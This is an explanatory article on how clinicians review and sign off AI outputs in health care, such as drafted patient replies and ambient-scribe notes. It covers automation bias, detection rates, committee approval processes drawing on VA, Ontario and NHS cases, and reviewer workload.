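# Human oversight and sign-off of clinical AI: review quality, rejection reasons and audit trails

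## What it means to sign off clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that produces something for use in a patient's care, such as a draft of the visit note, a reply to a patient's message, a mark on a suspicious spot in a scan, or a recommendation to an insurer on whether to pay for a treatment. Each such item, made for one patient, is an *output*. The usual safeguard against a wrong output is a *reviewer*, most often a doctor or a nurse, who has to accept, edit or reject it, either before anyone uses it or afterwards. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop". According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve outputs before use. Much now depends on this review, since two thirds of health care professionals reported using AI in their work in an American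 Medical Association study cited in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

### Two decisions called approval

When a hospital says someone has approved its AI, it may mean a sign-off or a system approval. A *sign-off* is a recorded act by which a named person takes responsibility for one output. A *system approval* is an organisation's decision to put an AI system, or a new version of it, into use.

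*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a large Dutch academic hospital made both decisions in 2024, approving a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages and then judging each draft. The tool runs on a large language model, software that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Before launch, a team wrote the prompts, the standing instructions sent to the model with every message, and tried each version on at least 20 old patient messages in each of four categories. They revised the prompts three to six times, until clinicians on the hospital's AI team judged the drafts good enough. Six other physicians then tested the tool for three months in a dummy copy of the record system. The hospital froze the prompts and opened the tool to clinicians who had finished a mandatory online course. These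 steps were all part of approving the system. Over the next 16 weeks, 100 clinicians made the other decision 919 times, each time judging whether a particular draft was right for a particular patient.

Neither decision can replace the other, because the testers never saw the messages that arrived after launch and the clinicians never saw the prompts. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the duties similarly, making the organisation responsible for procurement, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response, and the clinician responsible for interpreting the output in light of the patient's condition. A clinician who cannot inspect the training data, or tell from a single case that the system has started to drift, cannot take responsibility for either.

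The two decisions do depend on each other, though mostly it is the approval of a system that depends on the review of its output. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues say the clinician's mandatory review keeps the tool safe. If a hospital approves a system for that reason, the approval is only as sound as the review, and the Dutch study did not measure how many wrong drafts its reviewers caught.

### One reply, from draft to record

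The University of California San Diego's health system was among the first to build AI-drafted replies into its electronic records. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes several of these drafts beside the replies that physicians sent. One example shows the whole path from draft to sent reply.

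A patient writes that a painful knee has got better and that an elbow now hurts. The model generates a draft reply, typically in under a minute. If no draft is ready after four minutes, the physician gets the message alone. The draft opens by welcoming the news about the knee, then suggests that the elbow may need an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy, to be decided at the coming appointment. The physician sees the message and draft together and can choose "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". This physician starts with the draft, keeps its first sentence about the knee and replaces nearly everything else. The new reply explains that an x-ray is unlikely to show much without a fall or a blow, so the patient should come in for an examination first. The draft was 103 words long and the reply 59. Tai-Seale and colleagues note that clinical advice was outside the tool's scope, so the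 physician's review caught advice that the limit set at system approval should have prevented.

The reply then goes into the record with a signature derived from the physician's password. This signature provides *attribution*, which means it ties the action to one identifiable person. The system's access log records when the physician selected the message, started the reply and sent it. Together with the draft, these entries form an *audit trail*, a time-ordered record of what the AI produced, who did what with it, and when. Some laws, including the EU AI Act, require such logs. A *rejection reason* is the recorded ground on which someone refused or changed an output. As Tai-Seale and colleagues describe it, the San Diego workflow has no step at which the physician writes down why they removed the x-ray advice.

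*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, illustrates a fuller trace with an invented case. A clinician asks for a summary of a patient's options for blood-thinning treatment, strikes out one unsupported sentence and records the reason, and the log keeps the change. A later audit finds a pattern in the questions that the system declined to answer, and the organisation alters the configuration. Without the recorded reasons, a correction helps one patient, but the people responsible for the system learn little from it.

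In the San Diego design, replies built on a draft included a default line telling the patient that part of the message was automatic and that it was "reviewed and edited by" the named physician. In the elbow case, the draft already contained this line, with a placeholder name, before the physician had reviewed or edited it.

### Ceremonial and substantive review

Chaturvedi and colleagues call a review *ceremonial* when it amounts to formal sign-off, and *substantive* when the reviewer actively questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output. The elbow reply received a substantive review. If the physician had just glanced at the draft and pressed send, the record would have contained the same signature, default line and sequence of time stamps. The intervals between time stamps would not help much to distinguish the two kinds of review, because physicians with access to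 drafts took a median of about half a minute between opening a message and starting the reply, which is enough time to either skim a short draft or read it closely.

Software can guarantee that someone clicks to approve an AI draft, but not that they review it. Nearly all of the 40 patients in a study covered in TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* insisted that a clinician review AI drafts before they go out, and the researchers recommend that record systems block anyone from sending an unreviewed message. The Dutch hospital had such a block.

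According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, the literature repeatedly warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen with ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Most drafts look broadly right, so reviewers come to expect that the next one will be. They may notice an outright invention, but an omission or a tentative idea presented as a firm plan is harder to spot because the note still reads well. Clinicians often check the draft from memory after the patient has left, perhaps after several similar visits. Because the organisation introduced the scribe to save time, slow checking also looks like a fault in the workflow.

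Part of this is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence or the clinician's own judgement contradicts it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, defines it in nearly the same terms. Experiments have found this bias in clinicians reading medical images, among others. Preston and colleagues add that, across industries, neither training nor accountability appears to cure it. If so, a sign-off that only assigns blame does little to improve the clinician's review.

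*Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), describes the human in the loop as closer to symbolic reassurance than to protection. The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II thinks current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians vetting each recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's summary of his article.

Studies of what reviewers do with drafts give a more favourable picture. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. That is a large effect, but speech recognition transcribes what someone said,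 and its errors may differ from those of a model that composes text. The pilots also don't show how clinicians review drafts under heavy use. In the Dutch one, 919 messages among 100 clinicians is about nine each in sixteen weeks. People who use a new tool that rarely will probably check its drafts carefully, but they may not do so a hundred times a day. It seems fairer to say that review can work under some conditions than to call it reliable or worthless.

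### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

In a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen try to name those conditions. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they list four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene.

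Drawing on pilots' experience with automation, Ong, Merle and colleagues ask in *Flight rules for clinical AI* for an operational understanding of the model, such as which factors pushed a risk score up, rather than knowledge of the inside of a neural network. For someone reviewing drafted replies, the most useful thing to know may be what information the model received. In the Dutch hospital, it received the patient's message and selected items from the chart, including age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. Knowing which items were selected helps a reviewer identify information that the draft could not have taken into account.

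Clinicians need time to review AI output, even though AI was supposed to save them time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that clinicians at Columbia University's medical center replied to patient messages 29.5% faster when they used the drafting tool, yet overall response times rose by 8.6% after its introduction. The researchers attributed the rise partly to clinicians having to review and possibly correct each draft. Preston and colleagues want organisations to decide explicitly when checking happens and how many minutes to allow for it.

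Having the authority to reject an AI output is different from having the practical ability to do so. Authority is the right to refuse, change or replace an output, and Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that it depends on whether the institution is willing to accept the consequences when someone uses it. A reviewer can have that right but lack the means, for instance if the review screen does not show the chart or no one has time to write a reply once the draft is gone. The compliance guide on the EU AI Act calls for both authority and the technical means to adapt the system or switch it off, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. San Diego's "Start Blank Reply" button is a modest example of practical ability.

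A shortage of one condition can cancel the others, so an expert with full authority but only ten seconds per draft is guessing. Reviewers cannot grant themselves time or redesign their own screens, so the organisation largely settles the quality of each later sign-off when it approves and sets up the system. Van de Sande and his co-authors therefore spread the conditions across the system's whole life, from procurement to decommissioning. However, Chaturvedi and colleagues found few studies that test whether oversight intercepts harmful outputs at all, so nobody can yet say how much each condition contributes. Price disagrees with this approach over whether ordinary hospitals can provide such conditions for every output, which is a quantitative question.

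### Counting the errors that get through

In a hypothetical clinic group, AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients a day. Of these, 30 (3%) contain an error that could change a patient's care or what the patient does. Ten reviewers split the drafts equally, so each reviews 100 a day, of which three on average contain such an error. All of these figures are assumed.

These numbers are plausible. Clinicians at one American health system receive more than 5 million messages a year, according to WashU IT, or roughly 13,700 a day. In Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026), a family physician at Dartmouth Health says he gets about 500 messages a week, or 100 per working day, which keeps him working until 9:30 in the evening. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite a much lower load of up to 20 a day, so the ten reviewers have a heavy workload. The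 3% is the least certain number. In the Dartmouth study, six language models drafted answers to real patient messages, and they introduced errors and over-diagnosed often enough that some physicians did not want to use them. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Two rates describe what reviewers do with the drafts. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. The *rejection rate* is the share of all outputs, right or wrong, that a reviewer refuses or substantially changes. Only the detection rate enters the basic formula:

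errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If the clinic group's reviewers catch half of the wrong drafts, 15 bad replies go out each day (1,000 × 0.03 × 0.5). If they catch 90%, three go out. If they use *batch sign-off*, approving many drafts with one action and reading none, all 30 go out, each with a reviewer's name attached. The speech-recognition figures, read loosely as a detection rate, come to about 88%, which would let through three or four bad replies a day.

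The rejection rate is much easier to obtain than the detection rate but much less informative. If reviewers reject 200 of the 1,000 drafts, the rejection rate is 20% whether those 200 include 27 of the 30 wrong drafts or only six, the number expected if they rejected drafts at random. Three wrong drafts get through in the first case and 24 in the second. In the Dutch pilot, clinicians started from a blank page or kept less than a tenth of the draft in about three quarters of cases, but this may not be a sign of close scrutiny. The share of replies started blank ranged from zero in orthopedics to 79% in oncology, with the same prompts throughout, and much of that gap may reflect habit or how well the drafts suited each specialty's messages. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which drafts were wrong. One way is to place known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the ordinary outputs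 and count how many the reviewers find.

The detection rate probably varies, although the formula treats it as fixed. A reviewer in the clinic group who accepts everything is right 97 times in 100, so reviewers will learn from daily experience to accept replies without checking them. Suppose the group then approves a better model that halves the error rate to 1.5%. If reviewers still detect 50% of the bad replies, the number that get past review falls from 15 a day to seven or eight. If they trust the new model so much that they stop checking, it returns to 15.

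## How a committee approves a system for use

An organisation that approves a system carefully can estimate or control the volume of outputs, the error rate and the detection rate before launch.

Suppose instead that the clinic group's medical director tries the drafting tool for an afternoon and emails the vendor, "Looks good, please switch it on." That email is a system approval, but someone reading it a year later couldn't tell which messages the director meant the tool to answer, what error rate seemed acceptable, who was supposed to check the drafts, or when the tool would be reviewed again.

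In a structured process, a committee first writes down the intended use, then tests the system on local cases, lists the hazards, plans the human review, sets conditions of use, names an owner and decides which events will prompt it to reconsider the approval. The order matters because the committee has to define the use before it can test for it, and has to know which errors reviewers should look for before it can plan their review.

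American hospitals can find most of these steps in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued in September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the coalition works with health systems, technology companies and patient groups. Their guidance recommends a formal governance structure, a designated leader with technical expertise, and local monitoring after launch. A hospital can give these duties to an existing team. *Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Release Governance Frameworks*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes the guidance as non-binding.

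### Defining the intended use

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans, gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools and lets them enter patient information. In January 2026 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, warned that this put patients at risk. According to the inspector general's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two officials, one of whom led an institute with a staff of three, drove the VA's health care AI work through an informal collaboration. They introduced the chat tools for clinical use without involving the VA's patient safety centre, and the VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks.

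The VA Office of Inspector General published its final report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, in June 2026. Inspectors looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The department was also piloting an ambient scribe that drafts notes, which it had classed as "high-impact". That classification required testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. The department had not classed the chat tools as high-impact, so they got none of this. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool composes new text, including entries for a patient's record.

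The same job therefore had very different safeguards depending on which tool a clinician opened. A committee avoids this by approving a use, such as "drafting visit notes for a clinician to check", and applying the same requirements to any tool staff use for it.

### Tests that can stop an approval

A vendor's results may not hold in another hospital. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that outside researchers tested a model from the records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured its accuracy at 0.63, far below the advertised figure, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A regulator's clearance does not show that a system will work there either. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, cite a count of 903 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list. Manufacturers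 had reported clinical performance studies for 505 of them, and only 12 of those studies assigned patients at random.

Ontario ran its own tests when its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, was compiling a list of approved AI scribes that doctors could buy. The agency gave all bidders the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the scribes from all 20 approved vendors had produced notes with inaccuracies. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, nine included made-up information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

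These results barely affected the decision. Note accuracy was worth at most 20 of 530 points (4%), while a domestic presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points overall but no minimum score on any single criterion. A vendor with zero for accuracy, bias controls and security controls could still have scored 437. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended heavier weights and a minimum score for each of these three criteria. The minimum matters more, because points earned elsewhere can offset a low score on even a heavily weighted criterion.

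Some doctors who use scribes think the coverage focused too much on invented content. They argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the most significant finding was how far Supply Ontario relied on vendors' unverified statements about themselves. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had submitted no outside security audit or certification. Vendors also produced their test notes offline and only signed a statement that they had not edited them, so a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. If any did, the scribes were less accurate than the tests suggested. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025. The tools have probably changed since then.

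Two recordings are also very few, since a scribe that makes a serious mistake in one note out of ten would pass a two-note test 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The clinic group's drafting tool, with an assumed error rate of 3%, would make no errors in 20 test messages 54% of the time, and none in 80 messages 9% of the time. The Dutch hospital's prompt tests used at least 80 messages, which was enough to improve a prompt but too few to measure a 3% error rate. In 400 messages, the clinic group should expect about 12 wrong drafts, and finding exactly 12 would be consistent with a true error rate of about 2% to 5%.

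Testers need to look for omissions as well as inventions. The VA Office of Inspector General cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation in which 1.5% of the output was invented and 44% of the inventions were serious, while 3.5% of relevant sentences were missing and 17% of those omissions were serious. Serious inventions and serious omissions were therefore about equally common, at roughly 0.7% and 0.6%, though the two rates may not share the same base. Testers who check only for invented content would probably miss a large share of the serious errors.

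### Hazards and the clinical safety case

A committee needs to know how often a system is wrong and what happens to a patient when it is. English law requires both the maker of a digital health product and the organisation that uses it to answer the second question in writing. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain the two standards in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer assesses the risks in the product's design. Under DCB0160, each organisation assesses the risks of using the product in its own setting, from launch through updates to removal. A *clinical safety officer*, a clinician trained in digital safety, must carry out these assessments.

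The result is a *clinical safety case*, which *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a technology is acceptably safe in a particular clinical setting. The argument has to cover every relevant risk and how the organisation has dealt with it, so proof that the product follows a technical standard is not enough. In the clinic group, one hazard might be a draft that reassures a patient whose symptoms need same-day care. The safety case would give possible causes (the tool has no access to yesterday's phone call), the control (a nurse sorts urgent messages before they reach the tool) and the evidence that the control works.

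The quality of a safety case depends heavily on who writes it. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, safety officers typically qualify after nine to 12 hours of training, much of it self-directed and online, and then have to challenge senior managers during a purchase. Oskrochi and colleagues also know of safety cases that were lightly edited templates or copies of another organisation's document. A copied DCB0160 case is nearly useless, because these cases are meant to examine local conditions.

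### The planned review and the named owner

A committee that relies on human review to catch errors has to arrange that review. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organisations must designate people for oversight, train them and give them a place in the organisational structure. The committee needs to assign both kinds of oversight they distinguish: real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output, and systemic oversight, in which someone watches for patterns across many outputs and can have the system redesigned or retrained.

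Ontario's doctors received guidelines telling them to check the notes that AI scribes produced. Nobody required the scribes to include a sign-off feature for doctors to confirm that they had checked each note, and the Auditor General of Ontario recommended adding one. A sign-off would show who took responsibility for a note, but not that the doctor had read it.

Liu and Liu propose that the conditions of use in an approval specify the purpose, the patient population, the workflow, how far the system may act by itself, the required human oversight and one accountable owner. Some conditions belong in the vendor's contract, such as notice of important changes, access to version histories and logs, and the right to pause the system or return to an earlier version. Without those rights, the owner may be accountable for a system that only the vendor can inspect or change.

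In a 2024 federal survey, 74% of the US hospitals that used predictive AI said several bodies or people were accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors all check the same models. Having several checkers can help, as long as everyone knows who can switch the system off.

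### What reopens the decision

During the VA inspection, neither chat tool could search the web. The VA Office of Inspector General notes that the department has since reported enabling web search in one of them, Copilot Chat. The tool's answers can now draw on web pages, and tests from before the change are of little use for judging errors that come from those pages. A new model, prompt or data source can change a system just as much.

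The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend clear channels between vendors and the people who monitor each tool, so that those people can run an unscheduled check when they learn of an update. Liu and Liu propose that every approval of a consequential system expire at a set review date unless its conditions still hold. They would also reopen the decision after material changes to the system, its use, its patients or its vendor. A named person or body outside the team that runs the system, such as a safety office or a patient group, should control at least one trigger for reopening the decision, because that team may be reluctant to question its own project. Urgent security fixes would go through a faster procedure.

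Without an expiry date, a system can run for years on an approval that nobody remembers giving. Some English hospital organisations told Oskrochi and colleagues that they assess older systems only after a serious incident or when an upgrade is due. A council of clinical safety officers has defended a lighter approach to such systems, arguing that years of trouble-free operation suggest a lower risk. That argument holds only if someone would have noticed any problems. In one widely used English system, a coding error in QRISK2, which calculates patients' cardiovascular risk, went undetected or uncorrected for seven years and affected more than 260,000 people. VA inspectors searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year and found no mention of AI, but the system had no category for it.

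### How common the gaps are

The best American figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association sends to every hospital's chief executive. In Chang and colleagues' analysis of the 2024 survey, the response rate was 51%, and 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, which calculates things like a patient's risk of readmission. The table shows the share of those hospitals that evaluated their models.

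| Evaluation, 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| After launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Press reports often quote lower numbers from a *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues, which used the 2023 edition of the survey. The study covered 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those users, 61% evaluated accuracy and 44% evaluated bias with local data, MedTech Dive reports. Chang and colleagues give similar figures for that year, with 63% and 44% of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models, but their figures rise to 80% and 73% when they include hospitals that evaluated only some models. So some of the other 56% in the Nong study probably checked at least one model for bias.

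England's gaps look larger, although its law is stricter. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 National Health Service organisations in early 2025. The 204 that replied reported 14,747 deployments of digital health technology, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where the data allowed a calculation, 17.3% of deployments had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had neither. In the median organisation, about a quarter of deployments had both. Some organisations had never asked suppliers for the manufacturer's safety case, and others had no central register of their systems. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 technologies.

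The English figures cover all digital health technology, most of which may not involve AI, and the American ones cover risk scores rather than drafted text. Both rely on what organisations reported about themselves. Neither study measured the quality of the work, so a careful evaluation and a copied template count the same.

### Does a structured process lead to better decisions?

These surveys and audits count evaluations and documents. They do not compare patient outcomes under careful and careless approvals, so they cannot show whether careful approval helps patients. Such a comparison would also have to account for hospitals' resources. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models, and these hospitals may differ from poorer ones in many other ways. Liu and Liu call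 for comparative studies of their own proposals, including how much staff time they take and how much delay they cause.

Committee review can delay tools that would help patients. Liu and Liu concede that governance requirements may also duplicate existing checks and favour large organisations and established vendors. At the VA, one leader told inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", in keeping with a federal memorandum against unnecessary bureaucracy. People may also bypass an official route that is slow or unattractive. Among Ontario's public servants, the one approved generative AI website accounted for only 6% of use. In an Ontario hospital, an unapproved transcription tool used by a former staff member recorded a discussion of patients and sent the notes to current and former staff.

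But the memorandum that the VA leader relied on also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI similarly favor frequent checks for tools that inform clinical decisions and occasional checks for administrative tools. Skipping the process at the start may not save much time. Staff already use the VA's chat tools, and the VA now plans to complete its rules for their clinical use by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning.

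The case for structure therefore rests on particular failures that it could have prevented. It is strongest for the parts that are easiest to add. Ontario could have set a minimum score for accuracy with almost no effort, and writing down an owner's name and an expiry date takes a minute. The case for long documents is weaker because people can easily copy them.

### Institutional approval and public authorisation

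Even a careful committee may lack the standing to make some of the choices before it. Liu and Liu argue that a system can be safe, effective, legal and approved without being publicly justified. Their example is software that sorts referrals by urgency. Tests can show that it applies a definition of urgency accurately, but not that the definition is fair to the people it moves down the queue. Often no one takes responsibility for defending such a choice in public, which Liu and Liu call an "unclaimed decision". Individual consent does not solve the problem, because a patient who refuses an AI tool in the consulting room may still be waiting in a queue that AI has sorted.

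One proposal sets three minimum conditions for consequential systems: the people affected must be able to find out that the system is in use, they must have a say before the organisation fixes the system's purpose and conditions of use, and someone outside the team that runs it must be able to force a review. A small clinic could meet these with an existing patient advisory body, a few interviews and a notice on its website.

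The argument is a moral one, and Liu and Liu say that nobody has tested the framework in practice. Participation may also favour patients with time and confidence. The argument is most persuasive for systems that decide who gets care first. It is less persuasive for systems that draft replies, because a doctor can rewrite the text and a patient can ask for an appointment. Even with drafted replies, patients might reasonably want a say in whether they can opt out and which errors are tolerable.

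### A decision record for the clinic group

The record below is invented. It shows what the clinic group's committee might have written in place of the medical director's email.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Reply-drafting tool, with the exact versions of the model and prompts |
| Intended use | First drafts of replies to adults' non-urgent messages |
| Excluded uses | Messages about children or new severe symptoms; any reply sent without review |
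| Local test | 400 past messages, with two clinicians checking each draft. 12 drafts (3%) had an error that could change care. The committee had set a limit of 16 before the test. |
| Main hazards | False reassurance about an urgent symptom; advice based on an outdated medication list; omission of a question the patient asked |
| Planned review | One named reviewer reads each draft beside the message and chart. No batch sign-off. Reviewers have paid time for the work and record a reason when they reject a draft. |
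| Conditions | Start at 100 drafts a day across ten reviewers. Increase in steps to 1,000, and only while reviewers catch at least 90% of seeded errors at each step. |
| Expected errors | At 100 a day, one or two wrong replies go out daily if reviewers catch half. At 1,000 a day, three go out if they catch 90%. |
| Decision | Names and votes of the members, with the date. One nurse dissented and asked for a lower starting volume. |
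| Owner | A named physician who can switch the tool off without asking the committee, and a named deputy |
| Patients' input | Comments from the patient advisory group before the committee set the conditions, with its published response |
| Events that reopen the decision | New model, prompt or data source; new type of message; detection rate below 90%; serious harm; a request from the safety lead or the patient advisory group |
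| Expiry | 12 months. The tool goes off unless the committee renews the approval. |

When the vendor offers a new model that it says halves the error rate to 1.5%, the committee has to decide again. It could run the new model on the same 400 messages and might find six wrong drafts instead of 12. That result would be encouraging but weak evidence, because two equally good models tested on separate sets of 400 messages would differ by that much about one time in seven. The committee would need roughly 1,500 messages for each model to have a four-in-five chance of confirming a real halving. It could reasonably accept the new model on the smaller test, because the model only needs to be no worse than the old one, but it should not relax the review because of the vendor's claim. It would also repeat the seeded-error test a few weeks after the switch, when reviewers have had time to get used to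 better drafts.

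## How much a reviewer can check

The clinic group's committee let the drafting tool start at 100 drafts a day and planned to raise the volume to 1,000. Suppose the volume reaches 1,000 and the group's ten reviewers each have 40 minutes a day for drafts, or 400 minutes in all. Reading one draft properly, alongside the patient's message and the chart, takes 60 seconds, so the drafts need 1,000 minutes. If the reviewers spread their time evenly, each draft gets 24 seconds. These figures, like the others in the example, are assumptions.

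Twenty-four seconds is not much shorter than the median of about half a minute that the San Diego physicians took between opening a message and starting a reply. But a hurried reviewer has less time to compare the draft with the chart and more reason to accept it unchecked. Tiredness may make this worse as the day goes on, and because most drafts are fine, reviewers get little practice at spotting bad ones. Whether the group should review every draft quickly, review only some, or produce fewer depends on how much these factors lower the detection rate.

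### Relying on the suggestion

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 small images of stained tissue were tumour cells. Laboratories use this figure to judge whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts first worked alone, then assessed the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

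With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgements (7%), an expert moved from the right side of the 25% cut-off for one common test to the wrong side, in line with a wrong estimate from the AI. This is automation bias in a strict sense, because the experts had already got the answer right by themselves. In 29 other cases, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one after seeing a correct AI estimate.

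The 7% understates the danger in one respect, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. It may also overstate the danger, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes change their answer anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

The reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 judgements each. The countdown did seem to make them worse, as the experts' estimates in the reversed cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. That gap could be chance, because there were only 19 widely scattered cases on each side. There is stronger evidence that the experts relied more on the AI when time was short, because this result draws on nearly all of the AI-assisted judgements. On a scale from 0 (ignoring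 the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor sign that they have checked independently. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from a pile of cases rather than an on-screen countdown. A timed test of ten images cannot show what happens after several hundred.

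### Pharmacists and the number of orders

Hospital pharmacists do a comparable job at high volume, verifying doctors' medication orders before the pharmacy dispenses the drugs. Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, analysed a year of this work, covering 50 pharmacists, almost 1.9 million orders and 92 reported errors. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015) reports 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when pharmacists verified 100 to 200 orders in a shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400, and 11.11 above 400.

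Part of that rise is due to volume, because someone who checks twice as many orders with the same care will make twice as many mistakes. From the lowest band to the middle one, orders roughly double but errors more than triple, which suggests that pharmacists checked each order less well. From the middle band to the top, errors rise by only about a third, which volume alone could explain.

Ninety-two errors are not many to divide into three groups, and they came from voluntary reports. Such reports markedly underestimate medication errors, according to the National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007), partly because staff are short of time. The busiest shifts may therefore have the least complete counts, and workload could have a larger effect than reported. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* reports that most of the pharmacists, 31 of 50, made at least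 one error, and that the researchers wanted further studies to find a safe maximum number of orders per hour.

The Houston hospital's records offer little support for fatigue as a separate cause of errors. The evening shift had the highest error rate, but the night shift had the lowest, and the rate was higher on weekdays than on weekends. This pattern looks more like an effect of busyness than of tiredness. Fatigue is still a reasonable concern when someone reads drafts for hours.

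### Why people miss rare errors

Apart from the workload, review is difficult because people are bad at finding things that are seldom there, and 97 in 100 drafts in the clinic group's inbox are fine. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where people searched for objects on a screen. When the target appeared in 1% of the displays instead of 50%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

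Specialists also miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Half of them showed cancers, but they were added so slowly that the overall share of cancers rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 images in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in the clinic, so the signs of those seven were visible in the images.

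Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on them. By contrast, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

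The low-prevalence effect probably occurs because people stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. More time does not necessarily fix either habit. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that have failed in the laboratory, including a forced delay before people can answer and live feedback on which parts of the screen they have not yet looked at. A clinic that locks the send button for 60 seconds may therefore delay reviewers without getting them to read.

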